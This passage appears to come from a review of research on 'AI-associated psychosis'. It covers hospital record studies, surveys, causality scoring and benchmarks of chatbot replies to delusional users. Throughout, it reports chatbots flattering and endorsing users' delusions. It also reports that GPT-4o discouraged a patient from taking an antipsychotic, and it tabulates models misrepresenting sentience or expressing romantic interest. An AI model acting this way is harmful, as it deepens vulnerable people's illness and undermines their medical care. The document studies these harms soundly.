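Unlike user accounts and press reports, hospital records cover a known number of patients. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group at Aarhus University searched the notes of 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each, generated with ChatGPT. Of more than ten million notes, 181 notes about 126 patients contained one of these terms.

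Two researchers read the notes independently and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

In *New research*, Aarhus University's statement about the study, Østergaard calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg" because his group could find only those whose clinicians had mentioned chatbots in their notes. Such mentions rose over the period, but he attributes part of the rise to staff becoming more aware of the technology. He also says the study does not prove that chatbots caused the harm.

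Zachary Bergson and co-workers published the American study, from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 patients received mental health care at the center between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026, and the researchers judged that 28 of them (0.013%) had AI-associated psychosis. According to the abstract of the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, they first searched for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" among patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis, which produced 73 people. Three raters then read their notes and sorted the patients into three groups: the 28 with AI-associated psychosis, 17 who had used a chatbot without apparent effect on their illness, and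 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of a chatbot.

Some patients in that last group may have used a chatbot without anyone recording it. If all of them had, and chatbot use had made them worse, the total would double to 56. The percentage is a share of everyone who received mental health care, including people with conditions other than psychosis, so the share among psychotic patients must be higher.

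The Danish and Vanderbilt rates are roughly similar when the Danish count is limited to delusions. The 11 Danish patients with delusions amount to two per 10,000, compared with 1.3 per 10,000 with psychosis at Vanderbilt. The total Danish rate is higher, at seven per 10,000, mostly because it also includes eating disorders, obsessions, anxiety and other problems. Both studies could find only patients whose clinicians had typed one of a short list of words.

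Seventeen of Vanderbilt's 28 patients (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis. So were 3 of the 17 neutral users and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI but no recorded use, according to a Russian news report on the study, *Пациенты с ИИ-психозом чаще всего испытывали психоз впервые* (Лищук, 2026). Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are vulnerable because "they are hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

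That is plausible, but the records could show the same pattern for other reasons. Doctors look for a trigger when a patient is newly psychotic, so they ask about drugs, sleep, stress and perhaps chatbots. They are less likely to ask those questions at a routine appointment with a patient who has had schizophrenia for twenty years. The 28 patients were also younger than the comparison patients, and first episodes usually come early in adult life. A first episode also does not mean that the chatbot started it. The raters thought that a chatbot had set off new symptoms in only three of the 28 patients and had made existing symptoms worse in 18.

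### Whether the timing points to GPT-4o

Of the 28 patients, 24 came to Vanderbilt's attention after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Psychiatric News reports that the researchers connect this to the model's documented sycophancy. The rate of recorded cases almost certainly did rise. The period after the release makes up about 57% of the study window, so if cases had arrived at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 would have fallen in it. A split as lopsided as 24 to four would then occur by chance only about once in 800 tries.

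Chatbot use also grew. ChatGPT was released free to the public the day before the study window opened. It had 800 million weekly users by the time of *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, a test of its replies, and Morrin and colleagues put the figure at 900 million in 2026.

As a rough calculation, suppose that use among Vanderbilt's patients grew in a straight line from zero and that the risk to each user stayed the same. The first 43% of the window, before GPT-4o's release, would then contain about 18% of all use (0.43 × 0.43), and the period after the release would contain the other 82%. That would put about 23 of the 28 cases after the release, and the researchers found 24. The straight line is only a guess. The expected number would be higher if growth sped up over time or if clinicians became more willing to ask about chatbots.

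The release date is also only a rough guide to which model the patients were using. Only 15 of the 28 cases matched the search term "ChatGPT", and OpenAI released newer models, including GPT-5, before the study ended. The timing of the Vanderbilt cases therefore adds almost no evidence that GPT-4o was worse than other models, though it may well have been, and the logs of Ms. A and the man in London show it encouraging delusions. A useful comparison would need the number of cases per user for each model, but hospital notes rarely name the model.

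### What clinicians notice

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston who specializes in psychosis, told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected many patients after reading the news stories, but they never came (*What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, 2026). Torous thinks chatbots very rarely cause psychosis in someone with no history of it, and he warns that press stories may leave out a family history of schizophrenia or other medical facts. Clinicians at Vanderbilt, however, had the impression that more patients were arriving with delusions related to AI, so they searched their records.

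The two impressions are compatible. Even after May 2024, when cases were more frequent, Vanderbilt recorded only about one a month across its medical center, so most of its psychiatrists would have seen one or none. A clinician who specializes in psychosis and asks about chatbots might see several, like the Vanderbilt psychologist who reported seven patients in a year.

Torous also observes that people do not come to hospital saying that AI caused their illness. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because deluded patients rarely think they are ill. The software developer, for instance, blamed her husband for what the chatbot wrote.

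Clinicians report in surveys that chatbots come up often in their work, though mostly without a crisis. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026, and three in four had patients who had talked about using AI, according to Health Populi's *Most Psychologists Say Their Patients Use AI for Mental Health Support* (2026). In the same survey, 97% believed that chatbots could inadvertently reinforce negative behaviors, but this figure does not measure how many had seen it happen.

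The American Psychological Association reports that, among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated and 41% knew of patients using chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills. The 68% figure is hard to interpret, because a patient whose chatbot agrees with a delusion also feels validated.

A smaller survey gave a lower figure. In JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*, a third of respondents had encountered patients using AI for mental health purposes. Only 97 people answered, in January and February 2026, and they belonged to a society for professionals interested in digital psychiatry. The question was also narrower than the one psychologists were asked, since a patient can talk about AI without using it for mental health.

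South Korean psychiatrists have given the most detailed descriptions. For *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (2026), Kim, An and colleagues invited all members of the Korean Neuropsychiatric Association to take a survey in late 2025. Of the 408 responses, 311 had a usable answer to at least one of three open questions, one of which asked for any memorable experience with generative AI in clinical practice.

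The psychiatrists wrote about patients who consulted chatbots on their own initiative or formed relationships with them, and about using AI in their own work. They also described how AI had changed their dealings with patients, sometimes by offering a rival interpretation of the patient's problems. They reported dangerous or destabilizing situations under all of these themes. They thought that whether a chatbot helped or harmed a patient depended on how vulnerable the patient was and how intensively the patient used it.

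The Korean study can't be used to estimate a rate, because it asked about memorable events, which favors striking cases, and members with nothing to report could ignore the invitation. But it does cover patients who arrive with a chatbot's explanation and trust it over the doctor's, whom a search for psychosis would miss. That trust can matter a great deal, as it did for the 19-year-old who skipped his medication on Noah's advice.

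### Why the counts disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from *selection bias*, in which the people in a collection differ from everyone else in ways that affect the result. Someone who talked to a chatbot while becoming psychotic, recovered and never blamed the chatbot has little reason to fill in the Human Line's form. Someone whom a chatbot persuaded to see a doctor has even less. Newspapers are selective too, favoring deaths, young victims and disputes that have reached court. This explains why suicide deaths appear in 57% of Hudon's classified articles but about 2% of the Human Line accounts. Neither figure is an estimate of how often chatbot users die by suicide.

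Hospital records have a different weakness, *ascertainment bias*, which arises when some cases are more likely than others to be noticed and recorded. A keyword search would find the Danish man, for example, only if one of the staff who heard him mention ChatGPT had written the word down. The literature review *The Parallel Consultation* points out that patients may mention using a chatbot without revealing what they have told it. The note then contains the keyword but no information that a rater could use to judge harm.

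Surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients seeking psychotherapy in Germany. In the Danish records, only about one patient in 430 had a note that mentioned a chatbot at all. The comparison is rough, because some surveys sampled only chatbot users and the Danish period began shortly before ChatGPT was released. Even so, the Danish clinicians must have left most chatbot use unrecorded.

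Many people who come to harm may never reach a hospital. The 185 Human Line accounts describe lost jobs, broken relationships and delusions, but only 55 mention seeing a health professional. The real number may be higher, since some people may have left such visits out of their accounts.

The hospital figures may include patients whom chatbots did not harm, so they are not necessarily minimum estimates. Both hospital studies counted patients whose delusions were *about* a chatbot, and at Vanderbilt this was the chatbot's main role in six of the 28 cases. Torous gives the example of someone developing schizophrenia who decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. He says that person would probably develop schizophrenia even without the chatbot. The Danish researchers also used a weak criterion, asking only whether a note was compatible with harm.

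Østergaard and Sheffield both want psychiatrists to ask patients routinely about chatbots. That would fill in many of the missing records, although the number of known cases would jump as soon as the questions began. Asking every new patient the same questions, including those without psychosis, would be most informative. A hospital could then check whether its psychotic patients had used chatbots more heavily than the others before they fell ill. Notes can't show this if they mention chatbots only when a clinician thought to ask.

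## What a case can and cannot show about cause

Even if every hospital asked its patients about chatbots, doctors would still have to interpret the answers. A report that a patient used a chatbot and then fell ill establishes only the order of events. To conclude that the chatbot caused the illness, one also has to rule out that the illness led to the chatbot use, that something else explains the illness, and that the two coincided by chance. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no reported case has established a causal link. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" for the same reason.

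### Which came first

A case report can usually show that chatbot use came before the illness, but this is weak evidence that the chatbot caused it. In the 64 Human Line accounts that gave a length of use, Morrin and colleagues found a median of 12 months. Over that long a period, an illness could easily begin by coincidence. Psychosis also tends to develop gradually, so doctors can rarely identify the week it began. Timing is more useful for ruling out a chatbot as the origin of an illness, as with the 19-year-old who was already psychotic when his heavy use began.

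The illness may also have driven the chatbot use, which is known as *reverse causation*. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at UCSF who co-wrote the report on Ms. A, gives an example in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*. A patient of his with bipolar disorder takes a lot of showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not its cause, and Sarma thinks heavy chatbot use may sometimes be a similar sign. People in a first episode of psychosis often ask search engines about their delusions early on, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. They may now take the same questions to a chatbot.

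Reverse causation doesn't rule out harm from the chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Sarma also allows that a chatbot might worsen an episode that was coming anyway, or bring it on sooner. If chatbots only attract people who are already ill, a developer who makes them less agreeable will prevent no illness, but if chatbots also worsen episodes, that change could make some episodes shorter or milder.

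Case reports are poorly suited to telling these possibilities apart, because the clinician first sees the patient after the events and has to reconstruct them. Ms. A's log helps a little, because her question about an AI version of her brother suggests that she brought the unusual idea to the conversation and ChatGPT then elaborated on it.

### Other causes at work

A *confounder* is a factor linked to both the exposure and the illness, which can make one look like the cause of the other. Insomnia, for example, can trigger mania and also leaves more time to talk to a chatbot.

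Pierre and colleagues list many factors that could predispose a chatbot user to psychosis, including undiagnosed mental illness, recent trauma, a family history of psychosis, caffeine, cannabis, prescription stimulants and a belief in the paranormal. Ms. A had several of these and also described a longstanding tendency to "magical thinking". Pierre and colleagues suspect that some people whom the press describes as previously healthy had similar risk factors that no one found because no one took a careful clinical history.

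Sleep loss is hard to classify because it can be a separate cause of psychosis or a result of using a chatbot. Ms. A had already lost 36 hours of sleep while on call before she opened ChatGPT, which is a rival explanation for her psychosis. She then stayed up another night talking to ChatGPT, and that lost sleep may be one of the ways the chatbot harmed her. Putting all of her sleep loss in either category would therefore misstate the chatbot's part.

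Accounts from outside the clinic often leave out possible confounders such as lost sleep. Only 15.7% of the Human Line accounts mention it, whereas clinicians reported it in five of the seven psychiatric patients they described in detail. Psychiatrists routinely ask about sleep, but someone filling in a form about a chatbot may not think to mention it. Readers are therefore most likely to miss a confounder in the largest collections.

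### How many cases to expect by coincidence

Each year about 27 in every 100,000 adults develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. Suppose that a chatbot has 900 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's reach in 2026, and has no effect whatever on their mental health. The expected number of new cases among its users is then

900,000,000 × 27 ÷ 100,000 = 243,000 a year,

or more than 4,500 a week. Many of these people would have used the chatbot within days of falling ill.

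The estimate is rough. Jongsma (2018) found 2,774 new patients in 12.9 million person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year), a lower rate of 21.4 per 100,000. The total falls to about 190,000 either at that rate or at the original rate with 700 million users, the figure *Technological folie à deux* (2025) gives for ChatGPT. But the calculation leaves out relapses in people who already have a diagnosis, which would add to the total.

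The Human Line collection has 102 accounts involving delusions, and Vanderbilt found 28 patients in more than three years. Coincidence could produce thousands of times as many cases, so the number of known cases is not evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

Nor is it evidence that chatbots don't cause psychosis. If the chatbot raised its users' risk by 5%, it would cause about 12,000 extra cases a year, and no clinician would notice them among the other 243,000. *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series* (Vandenbroucke, 2001) uses a review of occupational diseases to derive a "rule of four" for when doctors can discover a hazard unaided. A single doctor or agency has to see at least four cases within a short time, and the exposure has to make the disease at least four times as common. Thalidomide easily met this standard, but a chatbot that doubled the risk of psychosis would not.

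Coincidence easily explains a case in which someone asked a chatbot for recipes and later became psychotic. It is less convincing for the 13-year-old who talked to a chatbot for five hours a night about the powers she then believed she had. In her case, reverse causation and confounding are the more serious alternatives.

Vandenbroucke describes how doctors handled a similar problem with aplastic anemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. The first published case, in 1888, was in a pregnant woman, and textbooks listed pregnancy among the causes from then on. More than a century later, Vandenbroucke and his colleagues questioned the link, partly because so few cases had appeared among the enormous number of women who had been pregnant since. In several of those cases, the anemia also had not improved when the pregnancy ended or had not returned with the next one.

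### Ms. A's relapse as a test

*Dechallenge* means checking whether a harm fades when the exposure stops, and *rechallenge* means checking whether it comes back when the exposure resumes. A clear rechallenge is among the best evidence a single case can offer, because the patient serves as her own comparison.

Ms. A's second episode looks like one. She became deluded while using ChatGPT, recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT and became deluded again, once more about her brother. But the chatbot was not the only thing that changed:

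| Factor | Before the first episode | During recovery | Before the second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | GPT-4o | Not reported | GPT-5 |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Antidepressant | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Sleep | Severe loss | Sedative at bedtime if needed | Loss after air travel |

Stimulants and antidepressants can both set off mania, and stopping an antipsychotic or losing sleep can bring on a relapse. Any of these changes could account for the second episode without ChatGPT. The timing also fits the lost sleep better than the return to the chatbot, since she relapsed after the flight, three months after leaving hospital. GPT-5 was also a different model, and it did little to encourage the second set of delusions.

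A proper rechallenge would have restarted only her chatbot use, with the same model, while her sleep and medication stayed the same. No doctor could ethically arrange that for a patient who has just recovered from psychosis.

Dechallenge evidence has the same weakness. The man in London, the 13-year-old, the 19-year-old and the software developer all improved after losing access to their chatbots or using them less, but all four were also starting an antipsychotic or changing how they took one.

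### Scoring a single case

Drug safety specialists use checklists to make such judgments more consistent, a practice called *causality assessment*. One widely used checklist is the Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981. It has ten questions, and total scores range from −4 to +13. A score of 9 or more means a drug reaction is rated "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". LiverTox, an American government reference on drug-induced liver damage, reproduces the scale with detailed instructions.

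Pierre and colleagues did not score their case. The table scores it as a worked example, following the LiverTox instructions. Those instructions call for a separate score for each suspected cause, so the table includes scores for both ChatGPT and the stimulant. An answer of "do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Points for yes / no | ChatGPT | Stimulant | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conclusive reports? | +1 / 0 | 0 | +1 | Psychosis is a known effect of stimulants |
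| Did it begin after exposure? | +2 / −1 | +2 | +2 | She had used both before admission |
| Did it improve on stopping? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | Antipsychotics could explain the recovery |
| Did it return on restarting? | +2 / −1 | 0 | 0 | Too much else changed |
| Other possible causes? | −1 / +2 | −1 | −1 | Lost sleep, and each other |
| Did it return on placebo? | −1 / +1 | 0 | 0 | No placebo |
| Toxic level in the blood? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | No such test for a chatbot, none reported for the drug |
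| Worse at a higher dose? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | No deliberate change of dose |
| Similar reaction in the past? | +1 / 0 | 0 | 0 | None before the first episode |
| Objective evidence of the event? | +1 / 0 | +1 | +1 | Hospital staff saw the symptoms |
| **Total** | | **2** | **3** | |

Both scores fall in the "possible" range. If the second episode counted as a true rechallenge, ChatGPT's score would rise to 4, which is still "possible", and the stimulant's would rise to 5, which is "probable".

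Under the instructions, the suspect with the highest score counts as the cause, which here would be the stimulant. The stimulant scores higher only because of the question about earlier reports. Such reports are a legitimate reason to suspect a drug, but any new hazard lacks them and so scores lower, as the early chatbot cases do.

Some of the answers are debatable. If Ms. A's beliefs about her brother began before her first chat, ChatGPT scores −1 for timing instead of +2. Scorers also disagree about whether a psychiatric symptom can count as objective evidence. The instructions accept direct observation by a qualified person as objective, but *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes an AI-assisted scoring system that classes all psychiatric disorders as subjective. A scorer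 who took the stricter view on both questions would give ChatGPT a total of −2, or "doubtful".

The questions about placebo and blood levels do not apply to a chatbot. The questions about dose and rechallenge are hard to apply, because a chatbot has no fixed dose and its developer may have replaced the model before the patient uses the chatbot again.

Drug reports usually have the same gaps, so these gaps are less of a disadvantage than they seem. In *Optimizing Large Language Models for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance*, Heckmann, Vermillet and colleagues (2026) had assessors apply the scale to 723 reports sent to the FDA. Every report scored 0 on blood levels, dose and earlier reactions. The assessors also could not give points for timing in 99% of the reports, because the treatment dates were missing. The average total was 2.5, close to Ms. A's scores. A chatbot case with a dated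 log documents timing better than nearly all of these drug reports.

The scale is also less reliable than its numerical score makes it seem. LiverTox cites a Spanish study in which two reviewers applied it to 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on only 45% of them.

The main alternative is the WHO-UMC system, from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, which works with the World Health Organization. Instead of giving points, it classes a case as "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely", and it has two more categories for reports that need more data or that no one can assess. It gives less weight to previous knowledge because its main purpose is to find unknown reactions. A case is "probable" if other causes are unlikely and the patient improved in a reasonable way after stopping. It is only "possible" if another explanation is equally likely or the effect of stopping is unclear.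 Both are true of Ms. A, so her case is again "possible".

AI-associated psychosis could probably never rank as "certain" in this system. That category requires an objective and specific disorder or a recognized drug effect, such as an allergic collapse immediately after an injection. A case without one cannot qualify, even after a successful rechallenge. Delusions have many causes, and no examination of the patient can distinguish delusions caused by a chatbot from other delusions.

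The category also depends on which harm one is assessing. Shah and Morrin think drugs are the more likely cause of the London man's mania, so the chatbot's role in it would be classed as "unlikely". Its role in his refusal of olanzapine would rank higher, although manic patients often refuse medication without encouragement.

### When one product attracts more reports

Regulators who receive many thousands of reports use *disproportionality analysis* to look for products that attract an unusually large share of one kind of complaint. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) explains the usual calculation, which starts from a table like this one. The numbers are invented.

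| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| All other products | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* compares the odds that a report mentions delusions in the two rows:

(30 ÷ 70) ÷ (100 ÷ 900) = 3.9

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.2. Analysts commonly flag a combination if it has at least three reports and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so they would flag this one.

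The table shows the number of reports, not how many people used each product, so the result does not mean that users of product A are 3.9 times as likely to become deluded. The ratio can also rise because a product has improved. If the company fixed the faults behind 50 of the 70 other reports, the ratio would rise to 13.5 with no additional cases of delusions.

Publicity alone can also produce the original figure. Suppose that product A has 8 reports of delusions and 70 other reports, which gives a ratio of 1.0. A newspaper then describes a user of product A who became deluded. Twenty-two other users recognize their own experience in the article and send in reports, bringing the number of delusion reports to 30. The ratio is now 3.9, although no one else has fallen ill. All 22 may be describing real delusions, but users of other products may have had just as many and had no article to prompt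 them to report.

Publicity about a drug raises the reporting odds ratio for a complaint only when it increases reports of that complaint more than reports of others. In March 2007, a Dutch television program watched by about two million people raised doubts about statins, which lower cholesterol. *Media attention and the influence on the reporting odds ratio* (van Hunsel, van Puijenbroek and colleagues, 2010) compared patient reports from before and after the program. The Dutch reporting center had received 154 patient reports about statins in the almost four years before it, and received 251 in the four months after. Most of the odds ratios changed little because complaints of all kinds had risen together, but those for muscle and joint pain were exceptions. Joint pain went from 10% of the statin reports to 19%. The program had mentioned both, but it had also mentioned depression and memory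 problems, whose shares did not rise by enough to rule out chance.

Chatbot coverage is probably more selective than the statin program, because so many stories have linked one product, ChatGPT, with one harm, delusions. Someone who became deluded while using a less famous chatbot, or who developed an eating disorder while using ChatGPT, has had less reason to suspect the chatbot. A high reporting odds ratio for ChatGPT and delusions would therefore be hard to interpret. Cutroneo and colleagues recommend using disproportionality only as a first screen, before clinicians read the individual reports. They complain that many published analyses skip this reading and present the ratios as risks.

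### When a single case is enough

Defenders of case reports accept most of these limits but argue that critics expect the wrong thing from them. In *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Russmann (2006) responded to Loke's finding that most published suspicions went unchecked by arguing that case reports exist to generate signals efficiently, with formal studies to follow. Vandenbroucke likewise describes them as highly sensitive to anything new but less good at avoiding false alarms. He calls Venning's figure of 35 correct reports out of 47 "amazingly good". The chatbot cases, however, are more like Venning's weaker group, of which little more than a third proved correct.

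Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, go further and argue that some single cases prove causation without any follow-up study. They describe four kinds and compare each to evidence at a crime scene:

- Doctors find the drug itself in the damaged tissue, as when a kidney stone consists of it. The culprit is caught at the scene.
- The injury is exactly where the drug went in, such as tissue damage where a cancer drug has leaked from a vein. Someone saw the crime.
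- A test on the patient reproduces the reaction, as when a patch of skin reacts to the drug only under ultraviolet light. Investigators have re-enacted the crime.
- A patient develops an infection, and the microbe matches the one in a live vaccine or a contaminated product. The culprit has left DNA behind.

None of these depends on the timing of the reaction or on rechallenge. Aronson and Hauben add that even a definitive case cannot show how common the harm is, so studies are still needed to measure the risk.

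The man with bromide poisoning comes closest to this standard, but his blood test is proof against bromide, not against ChatGPT.

Aronson and Hauben discuss kidney stones that contain triamterene, a diuretic. A stone made almost entirely of triamterene proves that the drug caused it, but a stone with only a little may have been forming already and picked up the drug along the way. For delusions, the nearest equivalent would be finding the chatbot's own inventions in what the patient believes. A log could show, for instance, that the secret mission a patient believes in first appeared in one of the chatbot's replies. That would establish where the idea came from, but it might not establish the cause of the illness, because a patient whose psychosis was already developing might pick up a chatbot's phrases in the same way.

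### What a log can prove

A complete and authentic log can prove what a model wrote. Even if psilocybin caused the London man's mania, the transcript proves that GPT-4o endorsed his delusions and discouraged him from taking an antipsychotic.

Saying that the model's words made someone ill, or more ill, is a separate claim. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the model had replied differently, which no log records. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) points out that a reply can appear to encourage a delusion without increasing delusional thinking any more than another reply would have. The obvious alternative, contradicting the delusion, often doesn't work.

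Pierre and colleagues write that chatbots "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in the formation of Ms. A's delusions. That is reasonable, since ChatGPT encouraged her as her conviction was growing and a few hours before she entered the hospital. But "clearly" is too strong, because she had other risk factors and we can't tell from the log what she would have believed by morning if ChatGPT had told her to go to bed.

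A developer can act on a case before knowing whether the model's replies caused the harm. A model that discourages a manic patient from taking prescribed medication has a fault, even if the patient would have refused it anyway, and the transcript is enough to prove the fault. A court deciding whether a company is responsible for an illness, or a regulator estimating how many people a model has harmed, needs evidence of how the model's replies affected people. The most direct way to get that evidence is to give similar people different replies and compare what happens to them.

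## Controlled tests of chatbots and their users

Nobody could ethically run the decisive experiment, in which a chatbot would encourage delusions in half the patients and challenge them in the other half. Most researchers instead test how models reply to simulated patient messages. A few have randomly assigned volunteers to different chatbots and measured milder effects, such as loneliness or certainty of being right.

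### How the tests work

Laboratory evaluations often use an invented user. Researchers can write all of the user's messages in advance so that every model receives the same ones, but then the messages don't change in response to the chatbot's replies. Having a second AI model play the user lets the conversation develop naturally, but no two conversations match and the AI may portray psychosis badly. Researchers can also replay the messages of real users who came to harm.

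Clinicians can grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them, but this is slow, so most large tests use another language model as the judge. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), for example, the judge reads the three previous turns (a turn is usually one message and its reply) and scores how far the latest reply validates a delusion.

*No-Harm-Jury* (2026), a paper on grading medical answers, cites a study in which different AI judges' scores agreed barely better than chance (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement), although each judge was consistent with itself. Scores from one judge are therefore more useful for ranking models than for deciding how dangerous any of them is.

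### Replies to a single message

For *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and her colleagues entered 158 messages into ChatGPT's website on 28 and 29 August 2025. Half expressed symptoms drawn from a standard interview for psychosis risk, and the other half were neutral messages of similar length and wording. The team sent each message to GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT. Blinded clinicians rated the 474 replies as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate.

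With the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for neutral ones. The odds ratio was 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto. Odds ratios exaggerate the difference in frequency when bad replies are common. For example, if 5% of replies to neutral messages were inappropriate, odds 43 times as high would mean that about 70% of replies to psychotic messages were inappropriate, which is 14 times the percentage for neutral messages.

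The three estimates are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap, but a direct comparison between versions showed that GPT-5 Auto did better than the free version. The free version's ratio was 26 in that comparison, so both numbers are cited. The study appeared in *JAMA Psychiatry* on 25 March 2026, and by then OpenAI had released at least two newer versions, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

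Researchers who test AI medical advice also find dangerous replies. *No-Harm-Jury* cites NOHARM, a test of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. In an earlier evaluation led by physicians, 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions were unsafe. The results are not comparable because the tests used different questions and definitions of harm.

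Models can produce such answers while scoring very well on medical exams. *No-Harm-Jury* argues that developers have measured accuracy much more than harm, and notes that standard benchmarks contain too few of the questions patients ask. For example, the man with bromide poisoning wanted to remove chloride from his diet, a topic few examiners would think to include.

### Conversations that escalate

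*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, a set of 16 scripted 12-turn conversations that resemble reported cases. In each, the user starts out lonely, curious or anxious, begins to form a delusion, becomes convinced of it and finally asks for help acting on it. In half of the scripts, the user states the delusion and the intended harm openly, and in the other half, the user disguises them as ordinary requests.

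A judge model scored each reply after the opening turns on a scale from 0 (challenged the delusion) to 2 (amplified it). Eight models averaged 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 did best (0.26), followed by GPT-5 (0.42). GPT-4o scored 1.08, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst (1.34). In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never advised the user to seek help. The models did worse when the delusion was disguised, which is worrying because real users may not state their delusions plainly. Ms. A, for instance, asked ChatGPT for "magical realism energy".

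In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played the user. The researchers combined five psychological vulnerabilities, including psychosis, mania and depression, with six aims, such as getting the chatbot to agree or to approve something risky. They ran each of the 30 profiles three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Replies were most concerning when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and they generally got worse as the conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest risk and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models were safer than older ones, except for Grok.

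*Nature Medicine* published the study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, in August 2026. According to the University of Oxford's summary, the automated scores agreed substantially with clinicians' ratings. The summary also says that when the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the later exchanges became safer. This is good evidence that one bad reply leads to others, at least with simulated users. Because those simulated users deliberately pushed the chatbots to fail, the results do not show how often ordinary users get such replies.

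Ten turns is still very short compared with the thousands of messages the 13-year-old girl sent. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a longer history. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe he is living in a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5. The team based the story on published case reports and on advice from psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. They then sent the same test messages to five models, either with no earlier conversation or after the first 50 or all 116 turns of Lee's. Each model processed GPT-5's replies as if it had written them itself.

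Human raters scored each reply's risk and safety from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it. Average risk was high for Grok 4.1 Fast (1.91), Gemini 3 Pro (1.60) and GPT-4o (1.51), and low for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.26) and GPT-5.2 Instant (0.12). GPT-4o's risk rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all 116 turns. GPT-5.2's risk fell from 0.33 to 0.04 after the first 50 turns. GPT-5.2 and Claude became more likely to question the delusion and direct Lee to outside help.

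The test used only one patient's story and, in nearly every condition, only one reply per message. The history also became more disturbing as it grew longer, so the design can't separate the effect of its length from the effect of its content.

One result conflicts with a published case. When Lee proposed stopping his psychiatric medication, all five models, including GPT-4o, advised him to consult the prescriber. But GPT-4o discouraged the man in London from taking olanzapine. Nicholls and colleagues tested the original version from May 2024, and the man may have used a later one. He was also deciding whether to start a drug, whereas Lee proposed stopping one. Either difference could explain the conflict, and researchers could easily overlook either when choosing what to test.

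### Replaying the logs of people who were harmed

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) built *DelusionEval* from the conversation logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm, some of whom they reached through the Human Line Project. They selected 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, in which the original chatbot had shown behavior they wanted to measure. The model under test wrote a reply to each user message for grading. The conversation then continued with the original chatbot's reply, so every model was given the same history.

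This test included the newest models of any study described here, though developers have since released others. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behavior, in excerpts chosen for that behavior.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented its sentience | Expressed romantic interest | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 21.1% | 70.0% |
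| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 59.2% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 71.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 45.4% | 50.0% | 30.0% |
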